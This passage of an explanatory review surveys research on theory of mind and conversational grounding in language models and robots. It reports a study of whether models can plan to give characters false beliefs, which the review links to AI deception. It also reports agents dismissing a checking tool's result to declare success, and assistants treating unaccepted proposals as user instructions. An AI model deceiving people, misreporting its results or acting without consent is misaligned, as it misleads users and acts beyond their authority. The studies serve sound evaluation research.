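Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations, but it struggled in the third unless it was prompted to consider what its partner knew. Most of the 13 smaller models made the expected choice in the second situation only 20 to 30 percent of the time, usually because the informed player did not account for what its partner didn't know. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the word lists for the ten scenarios, which may have helped it guess which word was meant to stand out.

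*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests in the same task whether models can say what others know and whether they can act on it. Several copies of a model were placed in a simulated house, where they had access to different rooms, knew different things and could send only a few messages. One agent might put a bowl on a table that another could not see. Afterwards the researchers asked each agent what another one knew. On a hard set of tasks, seven leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, averaged 45 percent on these questions, but no model completed any task in all three of its attempts.

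The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so handling the simulated house was not the main obstacle. But the score of zero on the hard tasks is less dramatic than it sounds, because the program that generated them worked mostly from examples that leading models had already failed, and success was required in all three attempts. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro completed 39 percent of its attempts and correctly answered only 28 percent of the questions about what others knew. Answering such questions is therefore not always easier than completing the tasks, though the two scores are hard to compare because one rests on a short answer and the other on a long series of actions.

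*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 in games against an opponent. In one game, the model played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a program that adapted to the employee's choices, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to more and less sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

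Most of the other models earned less than people in the employee game, but all those the researchers prompted to predict the employer's next move improved. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, even though its predictions were worse than chance. A model can evidently play better without understanding its opponent any better, so a good score is not enough to show that it can predict the opponent's moves.

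### Planning what someone will believe

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can plan actions that lead characters to hold particular beliefs. For example, to make Sally think that her marble is in the basket when it is really in the box, you could let her see it go into the basket, send her out of the room and then move it. The researchers gave each model a list of beliefs that certain characters should end up with, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. The model could move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change their state, but it could not tell the characters anything.

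Each task also had a version in which the model only read a story and answered questions about who believed what. The table compares the two versions for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, with percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Brought about all the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
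| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 0 |

The three models in the middle were clearly better at literal than at functional theory of mind. They answered about four in five sets of questions correctly but could bring about the beliefs less than half the time. GPT-5 did equally well at both and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, who did the tasks by dragging pictures around a screen.

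The characters in this test go wherever the model sends them, without suspicion. The test therefore measures whether a model can plan who sees what, which is only part of deceiving a person. None of the models tested is newer than 2025, so current ones may well score higher.

All the models that could do the tasks were better at giving someone a true belief than a false one. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for AI safety, since harmful deception relies on false beliefs. The reassurance is weak because creating a false belief takes more planning. The model has to keep somebody from seeing something, and people found this harder too. The lower scores show that these tasks are difficult, not that models are reluctant to mislead anyone. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5.

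### How far do the statistics of language explain success?

A model may be able to pass false-belief tests without any concept of belief. If John puts a book in a box and leaves, "box" may just be a likely way to complete most sentences about where he will look. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this explanation goes, using 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

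They used 192 versions of 12 short stories in which somebody moves an object while its owner is either present or away. For each one, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two locations:

log odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location)

If a model gives "box" a probability of 60 percent and "basket" 20 percent, the log odds are log 3, which is positive because "box" is more likely. The log odds should be higher when the owner was away during the move.

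In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds differed reliably depending on whether the owner had seen the object moved. The best models chose the right location 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for people. The average model was right 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. No model's log odds predicted people's answers so well that knowing whether the owner had seen the move no longer improved the prediction. What these models learned from text therefore explains some, but not all, of the human ability.

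Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The models in the main analysis all came from older families, and the largest had about 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The study therefore gives a lower bound on how much language statistics can explain, and a stronger model trained on the same kind of text might account for the rest.

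Language statistics could fully explain one smaller effect. People attribute false beliefs more often when a story ends with "John thinks the book is in the" than with "John looks for the book in the". Models do the same, and the size of the human effect is well within the range found among models.

### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also study how a model gets its answers by interfering with it as it processes text. The model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes these from one layer to the next. Researchers can copy some of these numbers from one run into another and see whether the answer changes.

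In July 2026, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used this method to look for the difference between what a character believes and what is true. They worked with small open-weight models from three families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The main steps were these:

1. **Set up a conflict.** The model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. It answers "blue" to a question about Anna and "red" to a question about the cup.
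2. **Find where the colour is.** The researchers run a second text with a different colour and search for a small part of the activations that carries it. They copy only this part into the first run. If the answer changes to the new colour, they have found what they call the value slot. Copying a random part of the same size has next to no effect.
3. **Try the slot on the other question.** A slot found with questions about belief also changed answers about reality, with 87 to 95 percent of its full effect. The slot therefore controls which colour the model gives, but not whether that colour is Anna's belief or the truth.
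4. **Find the switch.** The researchers take a text in which somebody has a belief about another object, in another colour. They copy a small part of its activations into the end of a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model now answers with the colour that Anna believes, and never with the colour from the other text. This part, which they call a router, selects whose version the model reports.
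5. **Take the switch away.** When the researchers removed the belief router from an ordinary run of one model, OLMo-2-7B, its correct answers about belief fell from 96 percent to zero. Removing a random part instead made almost no difference.

These models therefore seem to store beliefs and facts together, in the same format, and select between them when a question comes up. One router selects the believed colour and another selects the real colour, and neither could perform much of the other's function.

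The same slot also holds beliefs that a model has to infer. In one story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer about her belief about the cup's color changed in 99 percent of cases.

This is good evidence that the models do more than repeat the last colour mentioned or copy a familiar story. But the texts were short and followed a few templates, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. The mechanism may also not be specific to minds. In a companion paper, the same researchers report that a shared router also handles fiction, other times and events that might have happened but didn't. If so, these models process Anna's belief like any other description that differs from the facts. That might be enough to predict what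 she will do, and people may rely on a similarly general ability.

The study of nested beliefs used a related method to explain errors. The researchers blocked two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, from using each paragraph of a story in turn. Many of the models' wrong answers would have been right for a question with fewer layers of belief. In over 80 percent of these cases, the answer depended most on the paragraph that settled the simpler question. The models had used real evidence about what somebody believed, but for the wrong chain of people.

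### What passing a test shows

People who disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind often mean different things by it. Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal is marked on the forehead and placed in front of a mirror. If it touches the mark, this suggests that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be a good measure of self-recognition in children.

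This also responds to a dilemma posed by Kosinski, who argued that either models that pass the tests have a theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people either. Ullman replies that what a correct answer shows depends on how the test-taker probably reached it. Unlike a four-year-old, a language model may have read thousands of stories about misplaced marbles.

Researchers make the same objection to studies of apes, and Kano and colleagues tried to answer it by using a barrier that the apes knew only from their own experience. Giving a language model a problem unlike anything in its training is harder, particularly if its developer does not publish the training text. But when a model's parameters are public, at least, experiments like those of Steele and colleagues can test explanations of its behaviour more directly than any study of apes can, because nobody can copy a memory from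 one ape's brain into another's to see what changes.

Riemer and colleagues (2025) raised another objection, that the tests assume a consistency between prediction and action that people have and models may lack. If a child says that Sally will look in the basket and wants to surprise her, we expect the child to wait by the basket. A model's prediction about somebody may have no connection to what the model does next.

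GPT-5's results in the belief-planning test fit this worry. It succeeded in the acting version 82 percent of the time when it had answered all the questions about a task correctly, and 73 percent of the time when it had got at least one wrong. Its answers were therefore a weak predictor of whether it could act. But the human participants did only the acting version, so we don't know how much more consistent people would have been.

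One reply is that reliable use is what matters. If an assistant always keeps track of which colleagues have heard the news, its user has little reason to care how it does so. Keller and Eisenmann also describe the view that a system that learns about the world so differently from people should be expected to show theory of mind in different ways. On this view, failing to reason as people do is not a defect in itself, and tests of functional theory of mind are the right tests.

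The underlying process still matters, even though the reply is right about what users need. Nobody can test a model in every situation, so anyone who relies on it has to assume that it will also succeed in new ones. That assumption is safer if the model uses a general method than if it depends on familiar wording. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34 to 92 percent when it could choose from a list, which shows that a leading model's score can still depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

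## Common ground between people and machines

To hold a conversation, people have to work out what their partners believe and also make sure that they understand each other. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues developed the standard account of how people reach this understanding. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that partners take themselves to share. On Clark's account, what one partner says becomes common ground only once the other gives some evidence of having understood it, such as "okay", a fitting reply or the right action. Clark calls this process grounding.

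Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* that partners look for only as much evidence of mutual understanding as their purpose requires. Susan Brennan, a member of the team, developed this account with Clark. Air traffic controllers need to be sure that a pilot heard the right number, while two people chatting in a checkout queue can ignore a misheard word.

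The partners also try to keep their combined effort low. If Sue wants a particular paintbrush, it is usually less work for both if she says "the small one" and Jake asks, "With the red handle?" than if she spends a while composing a perfect description. Clark and Catherine Marshall proposed in 1981 that people also use shortcuts to judge what is common knowledge, such as assuming that both know what they can both see or have just said.

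### Describing tangrams

The classic experiment uses tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. They often look a bit like people or animals but have no established names. In the version that Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published in 1986, a "director" described the figures one at a time so that a "matcher", who had the same figures, could put them in the same order. Each pair repeated this for several rounds, with the figures in a new order each time.

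Suppose Sue is the director. In the first round she might say that the next figure looks like someone dancing, with a diamond for a head and one leg stretched out to the right. Jake asks whether the dancer is leaping, Sue says yes, and he puts the figure in place. In the next round she may say "the leaping dancer with the leg out", and by the fourth round "the dancer" is enough. She can use the short name with Jake because his question and correct choice gave her evidence that he sees the figure as she does, but she would have to start with a full description again for a stranger.

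Brennan and Clark call such an agreement a conceptual pact. It is temporary and holds only between particular partners. According to *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), a speaker who departs from a pact can confuse the partner or slow them down.

People who take part in a conversation understand it better than people who only overhear it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, describe a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Clark in which some people matched figures while talking to the director and others only listened. Those who talked were nearly perfect. The listeners got about 80 percent right in the first round and 90 percent by the fourth, but those who started listening in the third round got only 68 to 73 percent. Wang and colleagues gave transcripts of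 similar conversations to seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o. None scored above 77 percent on average in any round, and unlike the human listeners, they did not consistently improve as they read more rounds.

### Asking and checking

Language models of 2023 did much less grounding than people. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write a reply to the same conversation so far. They counted three kinds of grounding: questions to clarify what someone meant, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I see".

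On average, the model's replies were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain one of these. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28 percent of their turns and asked for clarification in 3 percent. GPT-3.5 asked a follow-up question in 11 percent of its turns and never asked for clarification. It tended to give advice without first checking what the problem was.

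Shaikh and colleagues partly blame preference training, which trains a model to give the replies that raters like best, but their figures for Mistral, an open-weight model, are mixed. In the emotional-support conversations, preference training reduced follow-up questions from 20 to 16 percent of replies but raised acknowledgements from 12 to 19 percent. Instructing GPT-3.5 to do more grounding raised its follow-up questions to 42 percent, well above the human rate, but the model often asked them where people did not.

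In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh and colleagues studied records of people using AI systems. According to a summary by Zeng, Li and colleagues, the models initiated grounding far less often than their users did, and early grounding failures predicted trouble later in the conversation.

Some of this gap is appropriate. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru doesn't need a clarifying question, but asking questions is a large part of a counsellor's job. Developers can change how often models ask. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train models to request missing information instead of making it up. However, *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that a clarifying question can make people feel understood whether or not the answer that follows is correct.

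### Puzzles with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o

Two studies published in 2026 tested grounding in tasks where partners must combine what they know. Both used models that were already old, so they are better evidence about how grounding fails than about what current models can do.

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. A "helper" could see a target pattern of four blocks, and a "worker" had to build it, choosing from 24 similar-looking blocks. Every puzzle used the same four blocks, so a pair could settle on names for them. The person was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see what the worker had built so far.

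Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the work, but they did not improve over four puzzles in either condition. Human helpers used fewer words over time only when they could see the work. GPT-4.1 as helper did so only when it could not see the work, apparently because it had stopped clarifying.

The partners did not settle on shared names either. GPT-4.1 kept using phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would have moved on to "the checkerboard". Most of the phrases it used for the pieces never appeared in its partner's messages, and the partners had fewer phrases in common over time. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, though, it mentioned the code numbers that its software gave the pieces, and some people began using them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This gave the pair a common vocabulary, but the person had to look up or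 remember the numbers.

In earlier experiments with two people, partners who could not see each other's work made up for it by checking more, but partners here checked less. Two exchanges in the transcripts may help explain why. When one worker asked, "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next step. Another person told the model to rotate a piece after placing it, and had to repeat the correction when the same piece came up in the next puzzle.

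Poelitz and colleagues did not test human pairs, so they compared their results with those of older studies that used different materials and often speech. Each combination of role and view had only ten participants. The short task might partly explain the lack of improvement.

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, without a human partner. Each copy had information or tools that the other lacked. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the copies completed the task, with and without added instructions on how to collaborate.

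| Task | Original | With added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the differences between two versions of a scene | 80 | 88 |
| Filling a grid when one can place only X and the other only O | 73 | 80 |
| Guiding a partner who cannot see the map | 55 | 68 |
| Describing a sequence of four tangrams | 34 | 46 |
| **Average** | **60.5** | **70.5** |

People succeed in 78 to 96 percent of attempts at comparable tangram tasks, though these differ too much from PARLEY's for an exact comparison.

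The clearest sign of a failing conversation was that the agents did not use feedback, which happened in 78.5 percent of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5 percent of successful ones. In one tangram conversation, an agent submitted a sequence, learned that two of the four figures were wrong, tried another sequence, and then resubmitted the first. In a grid task, the checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed an error in the tool.

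The added instructions told the agents, among other things, to treat their interpretations as guesses, process all feedback and change strategy after two failures. The overall improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.019), but the gain on any single task was not. Since a page of advice helped this much, some of the failures came from how GPT-4o approached the tasks rather than from a fixed limit. Other failures had little to do with common ground, because GPT-4o sometimes misread the picture. GPT-4o also identified the errors in the transcripts, so it may have missed mistakes of the kind it makes itself.

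### Shared names with newer models

Experiments with GPT-5 and its successors more closely resemble the original tangram game. In Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, partners took turns describing ten tangrams to each other. They went through the set five times and learned after each description whether the matcher had chosen correctly. Nobody told the human participants whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

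| | Two people | A person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first time through (%) | 81 | 54 | 56 |
| Correct choices, by the end (%) | 93 | about 70 | 99 |
| Words per description, by the end | 6 | about 30 | 56 |

Pairs of people behaved as Clark would predict, cutting their descriptions from 20 words to 6 while making fewer mistakes. Pairs of GPT-5 copies became even more accurate but barely shortened their descriptions, from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs did worst. They reused somewhat more of their earlier wording as the game went on, but much less than pairs of people did. Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people and AI can converge on shared wording, but it shows only this limited convergence.

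Part of the trouble was that people and GPT-5 saw the figures differently. In pairs of people, 68 percent of descriptions were analogies such as "the ice skater", and 12 percent described only shapes. When GPT-5 was paired with itself, 5 percent were analogies. Jones and colleagues therefore used a new prompt to instruct GPT-5 to use analogies and shorten its descriptions over time. Its partners then guessed that it was human 59 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent under the original prompt. Mixed pairs became more accurate and used about as few words as pairs of people, but they still made more mistakes and reused less wording.

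Zeng, Li and colleagues obtained worse results with GPT-5.2. Their 89 pairs matched pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds, and the same partner directed in every round. Accuracy rose from 80 to over 90 percent when both partners were people, but fell from 92 to 77 percent when both were copies of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85 percent and dropped by about 15 points a round.

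The fall in accuracy probably had more to do with the set-up than with common ground. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would cause any matcher to make mistakes. Zeng and colleagues had also switched off its extended reasoning and did not show it the pictures from earlier rounds again. In a handful of extra runs with reasoning switched on, two copies of the model still got 92 to 100 percent right in the last round. Accuracy was lower when GPT-5.2 was paired with a model from another company. It fell to 50 percent by the fourth round with Gemini 3 Pro and never got above 63 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, although there were at most two runs of each combination. Two copies of one model evidently do better than two different models, just as two people do better than a person paired with a model.

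Some members of both teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran the basket game with pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5, this time including the earlier pictures. They told the models in one prompt to be informative but concise, and in the other explicitly to make their descriptions as short as possible and to use very few words in later rounds.

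Accuracy was high with both prompts. GPT-5.5 still used about 710 words a round with the general advice, but roughly a quarter as many with the direct order. By the fifth round, it was describing all 12 baskets in 33 words, with names such as "rect picnic" and "tall cylinder". It reused its earlier words exactly and got 97.5 percent right.

GPT-5.5 can therefore produce what looks like a conceptual pact, but the opportunity to form one in conversation was not enough to make it do so. The instruction to be brief may not explain the whole change, because the two prompts also differed in other ways. The difference between people and the model may be more in motive than in ability, since talking takes people time and effort, while a model has no such reason to say less. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that extra training on examples of people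 shortening their expressions made models shorten theirs more, though still less than people do.

### Can repetition alone produce convergence?

Two partners may end up using the same words for the same things because they have built common ground, because both would have used those words anyway, or because each copies what is already in the conversation. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation using 45 pairs of GPT-5 and 42 pairs of people who had played a tangram game.

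They made artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different conversations. Suppose Ann and Bob have described a certain figure to each other several times, and so have Carla and Dev. Combining Ann's words with Dev's gives a pair in which both people have talked about the figure, but never with each other. If Ann and Bob use the same words because of their shared history, Ann should share more words with Bob than with Dev.

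About one turn in five in the real human pairs contained wording that the partners shared, and the odds of this were nearly seven times higher than in the artificial pairs. For GPT-5, the figure was about 98 percent both for copies that had played together and for copies that had never exchanged a message.

Overlapping words are therefore no evidence of common ground between copies of GPT-5, but the result does not show that they had none. Each of their turns was about eight times as long as a person's, and descriptions that list every corner and colour nearly always share some words. The score was already close to 100 percent, so a shared history could hardly raise it. The same test would be more informative if the models were told to use short names.

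Jones and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-5 does use earlier rounds. Two copies have the same vocabulary from the start, so vocabulary cannot explain why their accuracy rose from 56 to 99 percent. But the rise could have a simpler explanation than common ground. After each turn, both copies learned which figure the description had referred to. If the director later repeats the description, the matcher only has to find it in the record and pick the same figure, and neither copy needs to consider what the other has understood.

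When GPT-5 described a figure again to another copy of itself, it stayed closer to its earlier wording if the copy had chosen correctly than if it had not. This counts against pure repetition and fits Clark's account, which requires speakers to treat a correct choice as evidence of understanding. But with a human matcher and the original prompt, GPT-5's wording did not reliably depend on whether the person had understood, even though grounding would have been most useful there.

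Success at the task does not prove common ground either. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models work out which of the three photographs each had been given were shared. Two copies of GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, not far below the human average of 16.6. However, the models often announced their guesses and then copied each other's. Copying raises the score when the correct answers are the same for both players. GPT-4.1 scored over a point more in those rounds, out of a possible six, while people scored almost the same in either kind of round. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, its gain in those rounds shrank to about a quarter of a point.

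Convergence alone does not show common ground, because repetition can also produce it. A better test would replace the matcher after several rounds with someone who has not seen the earlier ones, and tell the director about the change. A director that keeps track of common ground should give the newcomer a full description, then go back to "the dancer" when the old partner returns. A director that merely repeats earlier wording would say "the dancer" to both.

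### How people treat a machine partner

Grounding depends on both partners, and people also put less effort into it when they think they are talking to a machine. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings with a partner they believed to be artificial. That may have been sensible, because chatbots at the time could do little with a correction.

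People still give up on newer models, often for good reason. In the basket game, some human matchers began by asking GPT-5.2 to clarify its descriptions and stopped when this didn't help. In the puzzle study, human workers asked for clarification less and less. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that the workers had learned that asking was pointless. Fewer questions between two people usually mean that they understand each other better, but here the helpers were still making plenty of corrections.

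In other ways, people accommodate a machine more than they would another person. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes experiments from 2011 in which people copied their partner's words more if they believed the partner was a computer, in both typed and spoken conversation, probably because they doubted a computer would understand anything else. This seems to be changing. A 2026 analysis of typed conversations with one company's language models found that users drifted towards the models' wording about as much as people do towards each other's. In Jones and colleagues' game, people also wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for another person. Nobody had told them what their partner was, but 83 percent of those paired with GPT-5 under its original prompt thought it was an AI.

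Both habits make it harder to build common ground. A person who writes at length has less need for a short name, and one who stops asking questions gives the model no evidence that it has been misunderstood. The low scores of mixed pairs therefore reflect the person's behaviour as well as the model's, and a more capable model might do badly at first with users who have learned not to bother correcting models.

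### What an assistant remembers as agreed

Common ground between people usually outlasts a conversation. Assistants that keep notes between sessions could in principle maintain it too, but they would have to remember who agreed to what. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (October 2026). In one of their examples, an assistant offers to turn down all future sales pitches, and the user either accepts or moves on without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and otherwise ask first.

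Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios of this kind and placed them in simulated histories of 18 sessions. An assistant got credit only if it both acted in the version where the user had accepted and asked in the version where the user had not. An assistant that always acted or always asked would therefore score zero, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.25.

No combination of four models and four memory systems scored above 0.23. The models, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash, are recent but built to be cheap, so the leading models may do better. Forgetting was not the main problem, because the models scored between 0.03 and 0.14 even when given the complete conversations.

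Memory sometimes made matters worse. Two complete assistant programs, Hermes and OpenJarvis, wrote their own notes about the user. They recorded between 86 and 100 percent of the unanswered proposals they kept as confirmed information or as facts about the user. They thus treated the assistant's suggestions as the user's instructions, although the user had not accepted them, which is a failure of grounding in Clark's sense. This also treats a one-sided proposal as a joint commitment.

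DeepSeek-Flash did much better when Chen and colleagues told it which proposals the user had accepted. Its score rose to 0.43, and to 0.73 when it could also reason at length. They then built an add-on that lists who proposed what, whether the user accepted and where the agreement applies, and checks this list before the assistant takes an important action. When the models had the full conversations, the add-on raised DeepSeek-Flash's score from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen3.8-Flash's from 0.13 to 0.49.

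Real users are seldom as clear as those in the scenarios. In a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues found that users ignored 24 percent of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41 percent only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they had agreed. Between people, carrying on is often enough to show understanding, and sometimes agreement. The models that Chen and colleagues tested responded to implicit acceptance much as they did to no response at all. An assistant that counted only an explicit yes would avoid acting without permission but keep asking about things its user thought were already settled.

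## Attempts to build shared attention into machines

Since the 1990s, some roboticists have been trying to build machines that can attend to things together with a partner, which the language models in those experiments were not designed to do. In *The challenges of joint attention*, Kaplan and Hafner (2006) set out what such a machine would need. They agree with Tomasello that two individuals looking at the same thing is not enough for joint attention.

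Kaplan and Hafner describe pairs of robots that only seem to attend jointly. Two robots may both turn towards a toy because it squeaks. In another pair, one robot may follow the other's gaze because it has learned that this often leads to something interesting, while the other takes no notice of the first. In the hardest case, both robots look at a toy bunny, and each registers that the other is looking, but one wants to play with the bunny and the other is only responding to its colour. They don't count this as joint attention, because the robots are not attending to the same aspect of the bunny.

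On their analysis, an engineer would have to build four abilities:

- **Detecting attention:** working out what a partner is attending to, for example by following their gaze.
- **Directing attention:** getting a partner to attend to something, by pointing or with words.
- **Coordinating turns:** taking turns, swapping roles and playing familiar games.
- **Understanding intentions:** treating a partner as someone with goals and plans, and predicting their behaviour from these.

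Kaplan and Hafner concluded that no robot had yet achieved joint attention, and that researchers had made the least progress on understanding intentions.

### Cog and Leonardo

Scassellati (1999), in *Imitation and Mechanisms of Joint Attention*, planned to give a humanoid robot called Cog the skills of joint attention in roughly the order in which infants acquire them. Cog would first make eye contact, then follow a person's gaze, then point to request things, and finally point to share interest, which is called declarative pointing. Scassellati thought that infants could learn to request things because adults hand them what they reach for, and could then learn declarative pointing by imitating adults. Imitation might explain how a robot learns the gesture, but not why it would point at something nobody can hand to it, such as an aeroplane.

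Scassellati had built only the beginning of this sequence. Cog had a wide-angle and a narrow-angle camera in each eye. Its software used movement to find possible faces, compared them with a template, and turned the eyes towards the best match so that the narrow-angle camera could pick out the person's eyes. Kaplan and Hafner credit Cog with eye contact but none of the later stages.

Other early robots could do more. Infanoid, for example, built by Hideki Kozima and colleagues, could point and look back and forth between faces and objects. In 2001 it would already have met the loose criterion for joint attention that many studies of children use, which is a good reason to prefer a stricter criterion.

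Leonardo, a robot built in Cynthia Breazeal's group at MIT, also monitored its partner. It followed a person's gaze to an object and then looked back to check what the person was attending to (MIT Media Lab, *Leonardo*). In *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (2009), Breazeal, Gray and Berlin based its design on the theory that people understand others by simulating them. Leonardo therefore used the systems that produced its own behaviour to infer what other people had in mind.

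Science News' *Body In Mind* described a demonstration in which a researcher hid cookies in one of two boxes, and compared the robot Leonardo's ability to take another person's perspective with that of a six-year-old. The comparison is too generous, because a six-year-old can do this with unfamiliar people and objects in many situations, which the demonstration did not test.

### What robots do in 2025 and 2026

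General-purpose AI models still have trouble detecting attention. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 1,360 photographs of a man looking at one of two to four objects on a table. In some he turned his head towards the object, and in others he moved only his eyes.

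The models, including GPT-5.2, did much worse than people at choosing the right object, mainly because they relied on head direction. They had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so these results may understate what they can do. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) found general models far behind specialised ones at locating what a person is looking at. The general models came much closer on social gaze, such as whether two people are looking at each other.

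Robots can use gaze well if they have accurate information about it. *Gaze2Act* (2026) describes a system that records a person's gaze from their own viewpoint and finds the same spot in the robot's view. A Unitree G1 humanoid used the system in 16 tasks and did better than comparison systems at choosing the object the person meant and at adjusting when the person's intention changed. By Kaplan and Hafner's standard, this is only gaze following, because the robot uses the person's gaze to locate an object but the person need not know what the robot is attending to.

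People can also direct a robot's attention with words. In *Eye, Robot* (2026), a vision-language model receives an instruction such as "Notice the man in the white shirt" and identifies the target. A faster vision program then keeps the robot's eyes on him.

Robots have had mixed success in getting people to share attention with them. In *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026), people played a word game with a small humanoid robot controlled by a language model. The robot's gaze did not help them find the words it proposed any faster, perhaps because they were busy listening to it. But they looked at the robot more often when asking it to confirm something, as people do with each other.

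In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) made a robot's attention easier to see. Its eyes, drawn on screens, showed a reflection of whatever it was attending to. The 33 participants told it to move objects and had to interrupt it if it made a mistake. They noticed mistakes earlier with the reflections than with ordinary robot eyes, although nobody had explained what the eyes were for.

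An engineer could combine these systems so that the person and the robot each had information about the other's attention. The combined system might still fail the bunny test, because neither gaze direction nor a reflection shows why somebody is looking.

### A kitchen shared with GPT-4o mini

A machine that works out its partner's intentions should be easier to work with. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a computer game in which a person and an AI agent make burgers together in a cramped kitchen. The game runs in real time, so the two have to keep out of each other's way and avoid preparing the same order twice. Fixed rules controlled much of the agent's behaviour, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, adjusted the agent's plans.

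The researchers could also switch on a module that modelled the human partner. At regular intervals, GPT-4o mini read the record of the game and wrote a short description of the partner's habits, such as dealing with urgent orders first and usually starting with the bread. The agent used this description to plan what to do next.

Eighty people took part, and the researchers kept data from the 68 who finished and played actively. Each played three games with the module on and three with it off, without being told what the difference was. The researchers also divided the participants into four groups according to who could send messages. The table gives the average of their best scores.

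| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
| Only the agent | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores. But when it was on, people agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me", by about a third of a standard deviation, and the agent's share of the work rose by about two percentage points. Messages did not help the teams, and most people who could send them averaged less than one a game. They only had to click a button to send a ready-made message, but they reported that this added to their workload and hurt their play.

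People may have been right to feel understood. They judged the agent by how well it fitted in with them, such as whether it avoided repeating their work, and the final score may be too coarse to reflect this. There is still little independent evidence that the module worked. In a preliminary test with a computer-controlled partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. The researchers call this a significant improvement, but they ran only ten games with the module and ten without, and the scores varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

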